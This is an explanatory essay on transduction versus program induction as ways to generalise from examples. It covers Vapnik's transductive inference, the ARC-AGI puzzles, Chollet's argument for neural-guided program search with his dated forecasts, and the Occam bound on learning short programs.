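# Transduction and program induction: two ways to generalise from examples, and Chollet's argument for the second

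## The two routes and the puzzles used to compare them

Transduction and program induction are two ways of generalising from a few examples. In both, the learner is given example inputs with their outputs, and a new input whose output is missing. A transductive learner predicts the missing output directly. A learner that uses program induction first looks for an explicit program that turns each example input into its output, then runs that program on the new input. Program induction is a branch of program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs from any kind of specification.

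The choice between transduction and program induction matters for the old question of how a machine could learn something new from very little data, as people often do. François Chollet, who introduced the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI in 2019, holds that strong generalisation of this kind needs programs, with neural networks guiding the search for them. His puzzles became the main test of both routes, and by late 2026 the strongest AI models had come close to full marks on them. Whether these results support his view depends partly on which route the models took, and therefore on how the two routes are distinguished.

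### A task with more than one answer

Suppose a learner sees that the list (4, 7, 1) gives 7 and that (2, 9, 5) gives 9. What does (8, 3, 6) give?

"Take the largest number" fits both examples and gives 8. "Take the number in the middle position" also fits both but gives 3. Stranger rules fit too. "Add the first and last numbers, then add 2" gives 16, and "If the list starts with 4, answer 7; otherwise answer 9" is just a lookup table.

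The examples cannot determine which rule is right, because all of these rules fit them perfectly. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. A learner needs some bias, because without any it would have no reason to favour 8 over 3 or 500. More examples would eliminate only some of the rules. If a third example showed that (5, 2, 9) gives 9, the middle-position rule and the addition rule would both fail, but the lookup table would still fit, and someone could patch it to fit any later example.

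### What each learner produces

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, defined the two routes side by side, with a neural network at the heart of each. Write x_train and y_train for the example inputs and outputs, x_test for the new input and y_test for the missing output. A transductive network t, with adjustable weights θ, maps the examples and the new input to a probability distribution over possible outputs:

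t_θ(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test)

The learner's answer is the output with the highest probability. An inductive network i receives the same information but returns a distribution over functions f, each of which maps inputs to outputs:

i_θ(f | x_train, y_train, x_test)

The learner draws a fixed number of functions from this distribution, discards those that don't satisfy f(x_train) = y_train, picks one of the rest at random and returns f(x_test). In Li and colleagues' experiments, the functions are Python programs.

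On the toy task, a transductive network might give 8 a probability of 0.6, give 3 a probability of 0.35 and spread the rest over other numbers, so it would answer 8. An inductive network might draw a hundred programs. Some would be `min(x)`, which returns 1 on the first list, and others would be `x[0]`, Python for the first item, which returns 4. Both outputs are wrong, so these programs would be discarded. Suppose that thirty copies of `max(x)` survive, along with ten copies of `x[1]`, the item in the middle position. A program picked at random from these forty would return 8 three times out of four.

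Both learners may treat 8 and 3 as candidates, and both may choose the same one, but their answers can't be checked in the same way. Anyone can run `max(x)` on the two example lists and confirm that it returns 7 and 9. The transductive network gives its 8 with a probability but no program to run. One could feed (4, 7, 1) back to the network as if it were the new input, but the network could pass by copying the correct answer from the examples it was given. Hiding one example and having the network predict its output is a fairer test. Here that would leave a single example to learn from, and a right answer on the hidden list would still be only indirect evidence about (8, 3, 6).

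In *RobustFill*, a study of networks that learn to transform text in spreadsheets, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) described agreement with the examples as necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. If the intended answer is 8, then `x[1]` is a false positive, meaning a program that reproduces every given example but gives the wrong output on the new input. The inductive learner may also have no answer, if none of its programs reproduces the examples, whereas a transductive learner, as Li and colleagues pointed out, always has a candidate to offer.

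The two routes get their biases from different sources. In program induction, much of the bias comes from the programming language. Python can express "largest" and "middle position" equally easily. In a language with no built-in maximum, "largest" takes a chain of comparisons while "middle position" is still a single step, so a search that tries short programs first will reach the answer 3 before 8. A language that treats its inputs as unordered collections cannot express "middle position" at all. Researchers often make such choices on purpose by building a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose basic operations suit one kind of task. When a network proposes the programs, its training adds a further bias, because it will propose some programs far more often than others. A transductive network has no language of rules, so its bias comes from its design and the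 problems it trained on. Training on tasks about comparing sizes would push it towards 8, while training on tasks about positions would push it towards 3.

### Vapnik's transduction

The word "transduction" reached machine learning with a somewhat different meaning. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, recounts in *Noninductive Methods of Inference* (2006) that in the mid-1990s he began to call the estimation of a whole function "inductive inference" and the estimation of its values at given points "transductive inference". In the inductive problem, the learner gets labelled examples and must find a function that does well on average over all possible inputs. In the transductive problem, it gets the same labelled examples and, in advance, the unlabelled test cases, and is judged only on how few errors it makes in labelling those cases.

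Vapnik offered advice along with the distinction: when solving a problem, "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". For example, someone who needs a function's values at ten points should not estimate the whole function.

His reason is partly mathematical. With ℓ labelled examples, k test cases and two possible labels, there are at most 2^(ℓ+k) ways to label the cases, however many functions the learner could choose from. Functions that agree on all these cases form an equivalence class, and the learner never has to choose between members of the same class. In the toy task, "largest" and "largest, unless the list has more than three numbers" are in the same class because they differ only on lists that are not among the cases. "Largest" and "middle position" are in different classes because they disagree on (8, 3, 6). The learner can also rank the classes before it is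 told which cases have labels. Vapnik ranked them by the width of the gap they leave between the two groups of points, preferring wider gaps.

Vapnik reported large gains from transduction. In a 2001 contest on predicting the activity of drug molecules, with 1,909 training cases and 634 test cases, the winning entry was right 68.1 percent of the time. A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, reached 74.5 percent when he used it inductively and 82.3 percent when he used it transductively. The extra accuracy came from seeing hundreds of test molecules at once, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles like the toy task, which have only one new input.

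When there are several test cases, transduction can make predictions that no fixed rule can. For example, a learner might be given a number line with 0 labelled A and 10 labelled B, and give each new number the label it can reach by the smallest steps through the other test cases. If the test cases are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 5 is labelled A, because steps of one lead down to 0 while a gap of five separates it from 10. If the test cases are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the small steps lead up to 10, so 5 is labelled B. Both answers are reasonable given the other test cases, but no single function from numbers to labels could produce both, because a function assigns one output to each input.

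Vapnik illustrated transduction with handwritten postal codes. In a chapter in Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), he proposed recognising all the digits of a code together. The learner in effect builds a new rule for each code, since the next one may be in someone else's handwriting. A plain vertical stroke could then count as a 1 on one envelope and a 7 on another.

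The distinction between transduction and induction is harder to maintain when there is only one test case. The same book ends with an invented conversation between three researchers, A, B and C, based on real arguments among its editors, Vapnik and others. A observes that running a transductive method separately on every possible input and recording each answer would produce a function, so the method was inductive all along. B, who defends Vapnik's view, replies that this argument fails when there are two or more test cases, but allows that the single-point case could count as induction with a class of functions that nobody has spelled out. In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni similarly noted that a neural network with fixed weights defines a function from inputs to classifications, and that this function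 is a rule even if nobody has written it down.

This applies to the transductive networks in the puzzle research. If the weights and the examples are held fixed and only the new input varies, the network computes a function. Transduction therefore does generalise by a rule, but not an explicit one that a person or a computer could take out of the network, read, and run on the examples. Conversely, the program-writing network of Li and colleagues is partly transductive if the mark of transduction is that the learner makes use of which new cases have come up, as Harman and Kulkarni understood Vapnik. That network receives x_test before it generates any program, while the one in *RobustFill* does not.

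Taken literally, Vapnik's advice counts against program induction. Finding a program that handles every possible list of numbers is a more general problem than finding the answer for (8, 3, 6), so it is exactly the intermediate step he warned about. A defender of programs has to show that this extra step is worthwhile, and the obvious first argument is that a candidate program can be checked against the examples.

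### A clash of terms

In the older literature on neural networks and programs, "induction" has the opposite meaning. Devlin and colleagues worked on tasks like those Excel's FlashFill feature handles. Given that "January" becomes "jan", "February" becomes "feb" and "March" becomes "mar", the system has to work out what "April" becomes. One of their networks wrote a program in a small language of text operations, roughly "take the first three characters and make them lower case", which they called program synthesis. Another network produced "apr" character by character without writing a program. They called this program induction, on the view that the network must have induced a hidden, or "latent", program in its internal activity.

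Recent work on ARC-AGI would call the second network transductive and use "induction" only for the one that writes programs. This difference in terms can make one result look like two contradictory ones. Devlin and colleagues reported that synthesis beat induction on their main measure, while Li and colleagues cite the same paper as finding induction superior.

Philosophers use "induction" more broadly than either group. In *The Problem of Induction*, her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henderson applies the term to any inference from the observed to the unobserved or to a general law. For example, if bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, we use induction to conclude that the next slice will nourish, or that all such bread does. Both routes are therefore inductive in this sense, and both face the problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, that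 nothing in past experience proves that new cases will resemble old ones. In the toy task, even a learner who assumes that they will still has to decide whether (8, 3, 6) should resemble the earlier lists in the size of the chosen number or in its position.

| Field | Answering directly | Finding a rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ARC-AGI research | transduction | induction, or program induction |
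| Neural program learning around 2017 | program induction | program synthesis |
| Statistical learning theory | transductive inference, for test cases known in advance | inductive inference |
| Philosophy | induction | induction |

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

An ARC-AGI task has the same structure as the toy task, but with coloured grids instead of lists. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which the first two versions of the benchmark share. Each task shows typically two to five demonstration pairs, in which an unstated rule has turned an input grid into an output grid. The test-taker must infer the rule and construct the output for one or more new input grids. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9.

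ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, the technical introduction from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives a very small example. Three demonstration inputs are 2 by 2 grids of zeros with one other digit in a corner, first a 1, then a 4, then a 6. In each output, that digit fills all four cells. The new input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. Several rules also fit these demonstrations. The designer probably had in mind "fill the grid with the one colour that is not background", but "fill the grid with the highest digit" fits just as well. This time both rules give four 8s on the test input, so a learner that infers the wrong rule can still give the right answer. In Vapnik's terms, the two rules belong to the same equivalence class.

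Real tasks are harder. Many in the first version involve a single transformation, such as letting objects fall to the bottom of the grid, while those in the second tend to combine several. In one task from the second version, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. The designers tried to make every task follow a different rule, so that memorising old tasks would not help with new ones. They also limited the background knowledge a solver needs to basic ideas such as objects, counting, symmetry and connectedness, and no task requires language or facts about the world.

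The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and fill in every cell. ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2*, the repository that holds the public tasks, accepts only an exact match, so a grid with one wrong cell earns nothing. This is a disadvantage for methods that fill in a grid cell by cell, because they can make a mistake in any cell, whereas a correct program, once found, makes no such mistakes. If a cell-by-cell method got each cell right 99.9 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete a full 900-cell grid without a mistake only about 41 percent of the time.

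The solver gets two attempts at each test input in the ARC Prize contests, although the repository's instructions still mention three. The second attempt reduces the problem of ambiguity. On the toy task, a learner unsure whether the rule was "largest" or "middle position" could submit both 8 and 3 and get credit if either rule was correct.

The format favours neither route in principle, because only the finished grid is graded, whether or not a program produced it. This makes the puzzles usable for comparing the two. The third version, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), abandons this format and has no example pairs. The solver instead plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

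## Chollet's argument for learning programs

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's actions because Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. This definition is part of an argument he has been making since 2017, when he was a researcher at Google known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks. He argued against relying on neural networks alone in an essay, *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), and sketched an alternative in its sequel, *The future of deep learning* (2017). He published the definition and the first ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In 2024 he restated the argument in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, a talk with Mike Knoop, with whom he launched the ARC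 Prize.

Put together from these texts, the argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced.
2. Acquiring a skill from little data takes abstraction, and there are two kinds. One compares things by their distance on a continuous scale, the other by the structure of discrete programs.
3. A neural network trained in the usual way is a smooth curve fitted to data, so it generalises only to cases close to data it has sampled densely.
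4. A program that recombines known parts can be found from one or two examples and still be right for inputs very unlike them.
5. The number of possible programs explodes as programs get longer, but a neural network's quick guesses can keep the search manageable.

Chollet concludes that strong generalisation needs a hybrid, a search over programs guided by neural networks. His premises about program search, if true, imply that it is a good way to generalise from little data. Only his premise about smooth curves implies that program search is necessary, because it rules out the alternative.

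### Intelligence as efficiency

In the talk with Knoop, Chollet compared skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as the need arises. A large enough lookup table could display any skill, so a high score on a task doesn't show how the system achieved it. Developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task (priors) or by supplying huge amounts of practice (experience), so a measure of intelligence has to discount both.

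The 2019 paper turns this into a formula. An intelligent system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations in the same task. The system's intelligence over a range of tasks is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

ω_T is a weight for how much we value task T, and θ_T is the level of skill the system has to reach. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum. Chollet defines the other three terms using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The solution is the shortest program that performs the task at the required level.

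- **P, the priors**, is the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- **E, the experience**, is the relevant new information in the training data, added up over all the steps of training and divided by the length of the solution.
- **GD, the generalisation difficulty**, is the share of the solution still missing when one has the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Both this missing part and the whole are measured after allowing for what the system started with.

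Suppose the solution is 100 bits long and the system's starting state supplies 20 of them, so P is 0.2. Of the remaining 80 bits, the best program for the training situations supplies 40, so GD is 0.5. A learner that picks up those 40 bits the first time it sees them has an E of 0.4, and its fraction is 0.5 / 0.6, about 0.83. Another learner keeps losing what it has learned and has to take in 100 bits before it reaches the same skill, so its E is 1.0 and its fraction is about 0.42. Both end up equally skilled, but the first learner's intelligence score on this task is twice the second's.

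Nobody can compute these values exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an arbitrary object, but the formula can guide test design. ARC is designed to hold priors fixed by assuming only Core Knowledge, and it limits experience by giving only a few examples per task. Core Knowledge is developmental psychologists' name for ideas that people are born with.

The definition does not favour explicit programs. Chollet counts both a network trained to play one game and a program written for one ARC task as skill programs. A network that learned new tasks from very little information would score highly even if no one could extract a rule from it.

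The formula also measures information and leaves out computation. This is in tension with Knoop's 2024 argument that solving ARC by generating over 100 million candidate programs per task would not quite be AGI (artificial general intelligence), partly because efficiency is a hallmark of intelligence. Such a search learns from two or three examples, so the 2019 formula might rate it highly, depending on how much knowledge its programming language contains. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency and took this as support for Chollet's framework. But it compared cost and performance, and the formula has no term for cost.

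Critics have questioned whether the definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet allowed in 2019 that many definitions could be valid and offered his as a useful one. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the definition can only set a goal, and the case for learning programs has to rest on the argument's other premises.

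### Abstraction by distance and by structure

Chollet describes abstraction as comparing several things, dropping the details that don't matter and keeping what they share. He holds that there are exactly two ways to do it.

Value-centric abstraction compares things with a continuous distance function and merges those that are close together into a prototype. Someone who has seen many handwritten sevens recognises a new one because it looks like the others. Program-centric abstraction compares discrete structures and requires an exact match, so close similarity is not enough. A programmer who has written one function to add up prices and another to add up weights may notice that they are identical apart from the names, and replace both with one that adds up any list.

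Chollet links value-centric abstraction to perception and intuition, and program-centric abstraction to reasoning and planning. People combine the two. For example, a chess player calculates a few lines of play move by move, but chooses which lines to calculate by a feel for the position. Chollet thinks transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are excellent at value-centric abstraction but badly suited to program-centric abstraction.

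The distinction is a useful description of two activities. It doesn't follow that they need two kinds of machinery, since a system built from continuous quantities might still store and manipulate discrete structures. In tensor product representations, a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed, each symbol and each position in a structure has its own vector, a list of numbers. To store the list (4, 7, 1), one multiplies the vector for 4 by the vector for "first", the vector for 7 by the vector for "second" and the vector for 1 by the vector for "third", then adds up the results:

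v(4) ⊗ p(1) + v(7) ⊗ p(2) + v(1) ⊗ p(3)

If the position vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the sum by p(2) returns exactly the vector for 7. A continuous code can therefore hold a discrete list that is fully recoverable. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) builds on this scheme with a technique called DISCOVER, and studies networks ranging from a small one that reverses lists to a large language model working on arithmetic, logic and code. Storing a list this way falls far short of composing a new program, which Chollet thinks networks cannot do.

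### Does a network only interpolate?

In 2017, Chollet compared deep learning to uncrumpling a ball of paper. The sheet is the data, folded up in a high-dimensional space, and each layer of the network smooths it out a little. Each layer's transformation has to be continuous, because training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that reduce the error, and this requires the error to change smoothly with the weights. The trained network is therefore a smooth map from inputs to outputs, well constrained only where there was plenty of training data.

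Chollet called what such a map can do "local generalisation". He contrasted it with "extreme generalisation", the ability to handle radically new situations with little or no new data. He wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people worked out the physics and succeeded within a few launches. He also claimed that most programs cannot be expressed as a network of practical size, or cannot be learned even if such a network exists. He considered sorting very hard for networks and programming out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them".

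The best-known attack on the idea that networks interpolate is *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun. They used a standard geometric definition, in which a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They argued that with more than about a hundred dimensions, a new point almost never lies inside the hull unless the amount of data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

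A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 training points, each made up of independent measurements, and a new point from the same source. The chance that the new point falls between the lowest and highest training values on any one measurement is 999/1001. With two measurements, it falls within both ranges 99.6 percent of the time. With 1,000 measurements, it falls within all of them only about 14 percent of the time, and the convex hull is much smaller than the box these ranges define. If networks handle new images well, their success can't depend on those images lying inside the hull.

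This refutes a literal reading of "interpolation", but Chollet's picture depends on distance along the sheet of paper, not on the hull. A new photograph of a cat may lie outside the hull of all earlier photographs and still be close to many of them along the sheet. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, least of all between a puzzle and training data drawn from much of the internet, so any success can be attributed to nearby data after the fact. In the interview, Patel complained that whenever models did handle novelty, Chollet called it interpolation. Chollet answered that if interpolation could handle every kind of novelty, language models would already be AGI. That shows some novelty was beyond them in 2024, but it gives no independent test of which successes count as interpolation.

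Smoothness alone also rules out little. The possible ARC grids are a finite set of separate points, and a smooth surface can pass through any such set, so for any rule, some smooth function matches it on every possible grid. The open question is which function training will find, and how much data it will need.

Networks do sometimes learn algorithms. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It represented the numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle, a method that also works for pairs missing from its training. This counts against the claim that networks cannot hold algorithms. It counts less strongly against the claim about data, because the network had trained on about 30 percent of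 all possible pairs, a very dense sample.

Patel brought up grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and much later begins to generalise. Chollet attributed this to compression, saying that the stored mapping starts to work on new cases as training makes it simpler. He called the result "memorization plus regularization". When Patel suggested that this was simply generalisation, Chollet agreed that it led to generalisation.

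By 2024 Chollet was basing his argument more on how models behave than on geometry. His main example was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that language models could do it for shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at an unusual shift such as nine. A system that had the general algorithm would handle nine as easily as three. He inferred that language models store specific cases, retrieve whichever fits the prompt and fail when nothing fits.

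The example shows that those models had not learned that algorithm in general form, but it doesn't show that no network could. Patel suggested that a transformer's middle layers might be searching for and combining small programs. "Possibly. Why not?" Chollet replied, but he added that models able to put together even simple new programs ought to be able to solve ARC. Models have since solved it. By his reasoning, either they have learned to compose new programs, or so much of their training resembled ARC that the puzzles were no longer new to them.

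### Can data buy general ability?

Patel's deeper objection was that the second explanation might not matter. If a model has seen nearly everything, it can do what people do, so why should it have to cope with the unfamiliar?

Chollet answered that the world keeps changing. Someone who trains on millions of tasks has still seen "zero percent of the total space", because the space of possible tasks is infinite. In a static world, evolution would have encoded the best behaviour in our genes, as he thinks it largely did for insects. He accepted that memorisation could automate almost any job that stays the same, and that this would be valuable.

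The argument from change shows that a fixed set of answers is not enough, but Patel claimed that training on a great many tasks produces something different, an ability to learn new ones. His example was Google's Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet said he assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. Neither he nor Patel offered evidence on whether it had.

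Chollet's own definition supports the opposing view on this point. The formula penalises only information relevant to the task. If training gave a model general tools that slightly shortened the solutions to thousands of different tasks, its priors on any one task would be small and it could learn each task efficiently, so it would count as intelligent however much data it was trained on. Chollet granted part of this in the interview when he said that bigger models learn from fewer examples because they have more reusable building blocks. He added that this helps only when the new pattern matches the old ones well.

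Experiments can test how widely the building blocks apply, provided the training tasks differ enough from the test tasks. Chollet's reservation about ARC itself was that "with enough scale, you can always cheat." He said someone could write hundreds of thousands of ARC-like tasks, use a computer to turn them into hundreds of millions, and cover enough of the possibilities to score highly.

Patel also objected to a double standard. We don't say that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra, even though children need years of drill to get there. Chollet partly agreed, saying that most of what people learn at school is memorisation and that people who add numbers are running a stored program. But in his view, people, unlike language models, can also put together a new program when no stored one fits. He and Patel agreed that language models sit somewhere on a spectrum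 of generalisation, but disagreed about whether more training could take a model to the far end of it or whether that would need a different kind of architecture.

### Program search with a network as its guide

Chollet compares deep learning with program synthesis. In deep learning, the model is a smooth function and the learning method is gradient descent, which always has a signal for how to adjust the model. It is computationally efficient but needs a lot of data. In program synthesis, the model is a graph of operations from a domain-specific language (DSL), and the learning method is to try combinations of operations until one fits. This can work from one or two examples, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to search.

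Suppose a DSL has 50 operations and the right program is a chain of six. There are 50^6, or about 15.6 billion, chains of that length. If a neural network can use the grids to narrow the choice at each step to the five most promising operations, only 5^6, or 15,625, chains remain, a millionfold reduction. But the narrower search can miss the right program. If the right operation is among the five 95 percent of the time at each step, the search will contain the right chain only about 74 percent of the time.

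Chollet proposed two ways of combining neural networks and programs. A network can turn a raw grid into objects that a program can work with, or it can guide the search for a program by suggesting what to try next and estimating whether a half-finished program is worth continuing. He compared this guidance to a map of the Paris metro. Finding a route between stations is a discrete problem, but once the stations are laid out on a map, you can see roughly which direction to go.

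In his 2017 sequel, Chollet imagined that the parts would come from a shared library that grows with use. Whenever the system writes similar subroutines for several tasks, it makes a general version and stores it, much as software engineers do. Some of these parts could be neural networks and others ordinary algorithms. Such a library answers the objection to program search that a person who writes a DSL for ARC has already done much of the abstracting. It also reintroduces a good deal of learning from past data. If the library came from thousands of earlier tasks, the difficulty of a new task would depend on how well the library suited it, and Chollet says much the same of language models.

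The search may also end in a false positive, a program that fits the examples but does not generalise. In 2019 Chollet outlined an ARC solver that would generate candidate programs in a DSL and rank them by simplicity or likelihood, but warned that he did not expect the simplest program that fitted the examples to generalise well. Premise 4 is therefore true only of the right program, and the search must include a good way to choose it. Learning theory addresses how many examples that takes.

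The early contests gave Chollet some support. In the talk, he recalled predicting in 2020 that the winning ARC entries would use program synthesis. They did, though the winner solved only about a fifth of the tasks. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs per task, kept those that passed the examples, and scored 43 percent on the public leaderboard. Knoop called this brute force, because accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of programs. But GPT-4o was already guiding the search, since it saw the puzzle and wrote plausible Python for it, where random Python would have solved nothing.

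Work in 2026 bears more directly on the hybrid. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program searcher without a neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The pair scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard, which they present as evidence that the two are better together than either alone. Their hybrid pools the answers of two separate solvers, so it doesn't test Chollet's more specific idea of a network guiding the search. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that idea in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened,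 and plan with it.

These results suggest that the hybrid is effective but not indispensable. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard setup that did not impose a program search from outside. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. Chollet could reply that the model might be doing something equivalent to program search in its reasoning, which would bring the argument back to what happens inside the network.

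### Predictions and revisions

Chollet has made several dated forecasts that can be checked, the most important of them about ARC. In October 2024 he expected someone to solve it within a few years, using a method built directly on combining deep learning with program search. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported that four teams had scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 test by December 2026, and credited the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time.

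| Date | Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | No amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into a codebase | Wrong: language models write working software |
| May 2017 | Research would turn to generating networks with built-in loops and other programming tools, a more tractable goal than generating source code | Mostly wrong: models that write ordinary source code became the main approach |
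| June 2024 | A language model was unlikely to reach 80 percent on ARC within a year | Wrong if OpenAI's o3 counts as a language model: it passed 80 percent in December 2024, with very heavy computation |
| June 2024 | There would be more software engineers in five years, not fewer | Not due until 2029 |
| October 2024 | ARC would fall within a few years to a mix of deep learning and program search | Right on timing, disputed on method |
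| October 2024 (Knoop) | The winning solution would come from an outsider, not a commercial laboratory | Partly right: independent teams passed the contest's threshold on ARC-AGI-2, but OpenAI had been first to a comparable score on the original ARC |

The forecasts about what networks could never do, which all relied on the premise about smooth curves, have fared worst. The forecasts that program search would be useful have held up better, although the searching was often done by language models, which Chollet had described in the interview as an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI.

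Chollet had already changed his position before AI systems beat ARC. In 2017 he doubted that networks could represent most programs. By 2024 he said that language models "can encode solution programs just fine" for tasks they have seen, and that the need to compress forces them to build new programs partly out of old ones. He had moved the limit from running an algorithm to composing a new one. This made his view easier to defend but harder to test from a model's answers, since a composed program and a retrieved one can give the same answer.

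Chollet made a larger revision to his view in December 2024. In October he had said that language models could not adapt to the slightest novelty and that this limit was intrinsic to all deep learning. When o3 succeeded on ARC, he called it a breakthrough and accepted that it could adapt to tasks that were new to it. He kept his theory by interpreting o3 as a kind of program search in natural language.

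Chollet continued to pursue explicit programs. In January 2025 he and Knoop announced Ndea, a laboratory devoted to program synthesis guided by deep learning, and that June he described its plans in a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School. The plans closely resemble the 2017 sketch. The system would assemble a program for each new task from a growing library of parts, with neural networks guiding the search. Ndea's first milestone was to solve ARC-AGI with a system that starts with no knowledge of ARC-AGI.

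That milestone matches the condition he had given Patel a year earlier. Patel had asked whether a model that scored 80 percent on ARC would put us on track for AGI. He answered "Quite possibly, yes", but wanted the model's training to contain nothing designed to anticipate the test.

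## Why a short program might be learned from few examples

Chollet's claim that a learner can find the right program from one or two examples has a counterpart in learning theory called the Occam bound. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published it in 1987 and named it after Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations. The theorem guarantees that a short program that fits enough examples will usually be right about new cases, and it specifies how many examples are enough.

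### The Occam bound

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, prove the theorem in a few lines. Suppose a learner has m examples drawn independently from one source and will face new inputs from the same source. A program's error is the probability that its output on a new input is wrong. A program is bad if its error is higher than a chosen threshold ε, such as 5 percent.

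1. A given bad program gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm).
2. There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the examples is at most 2^L · e^(−εm).
3. Set this chance equal to δ, the risk one is willing to run, and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m examples satisfies

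error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

For a program of 100 bits and a δ of 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3. Reaching an error of 5 percent takes 72.3 / 0.05, or about 1,450 examples. The Python expression `max(x)` has six characters, or 42 bits at seven bits per character, and takes about 640 examples for the same error and δ.

The bound also explains why a learner gains nothing by fitting the data with a lookup table. A table of m unrelated yes-or-no answers takes at least m bits, so the bound on its error rate can't fall below ln 2, or about 69 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

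The proof works because there are few short programs, and it uses their simplicity in no other way. The same arithmetic would apply if someone wrote down 2^100 convoluted rules before seeing any data and one of them fitted the examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the more general point that a learning algorithm needs a simple class of models to choose from to guarantee that performance on the examples carries over to new cases.

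The theorem covers only new inputs from the same source, whereas Chollet holds that the right program will also handle inputs very unlike the examples. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) comes closer to this stronger claim. It studies learners that train on short inputs and must then be right on inputs of every length. If any learner can guarantee this after training on inputs up to a length that can be computed in advance, so can the learner that picks the simplest rule fitting the data. But finding the simplest rule is computationally intractable in general.

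### With only three examples

A typical ARC task has about three demonstration pairs. If we set m = 3 in the formula and keep δ at 0.05, the bound on a one-bit program's error rate is (0.7 + 3.0) / 3, or 1.23. An error rate can't exceed 1, and longer programs have higher bounds, so the bound doesn't limit the error of any program.

Learning from three examples may still be possible, because the theorem gives a number of examples that is always enough, and a particular problem may need far fewer. But if people or machines do learn ARC rules from three pairs, something the simple bound leaves out must be helping them.

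One candidate is a better prior, meaning the probabilities that a learner gives to different rules before it sees the examples. The simple bound charges every L-bit program the same L bits. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a version that charges for improbability instead:

error ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

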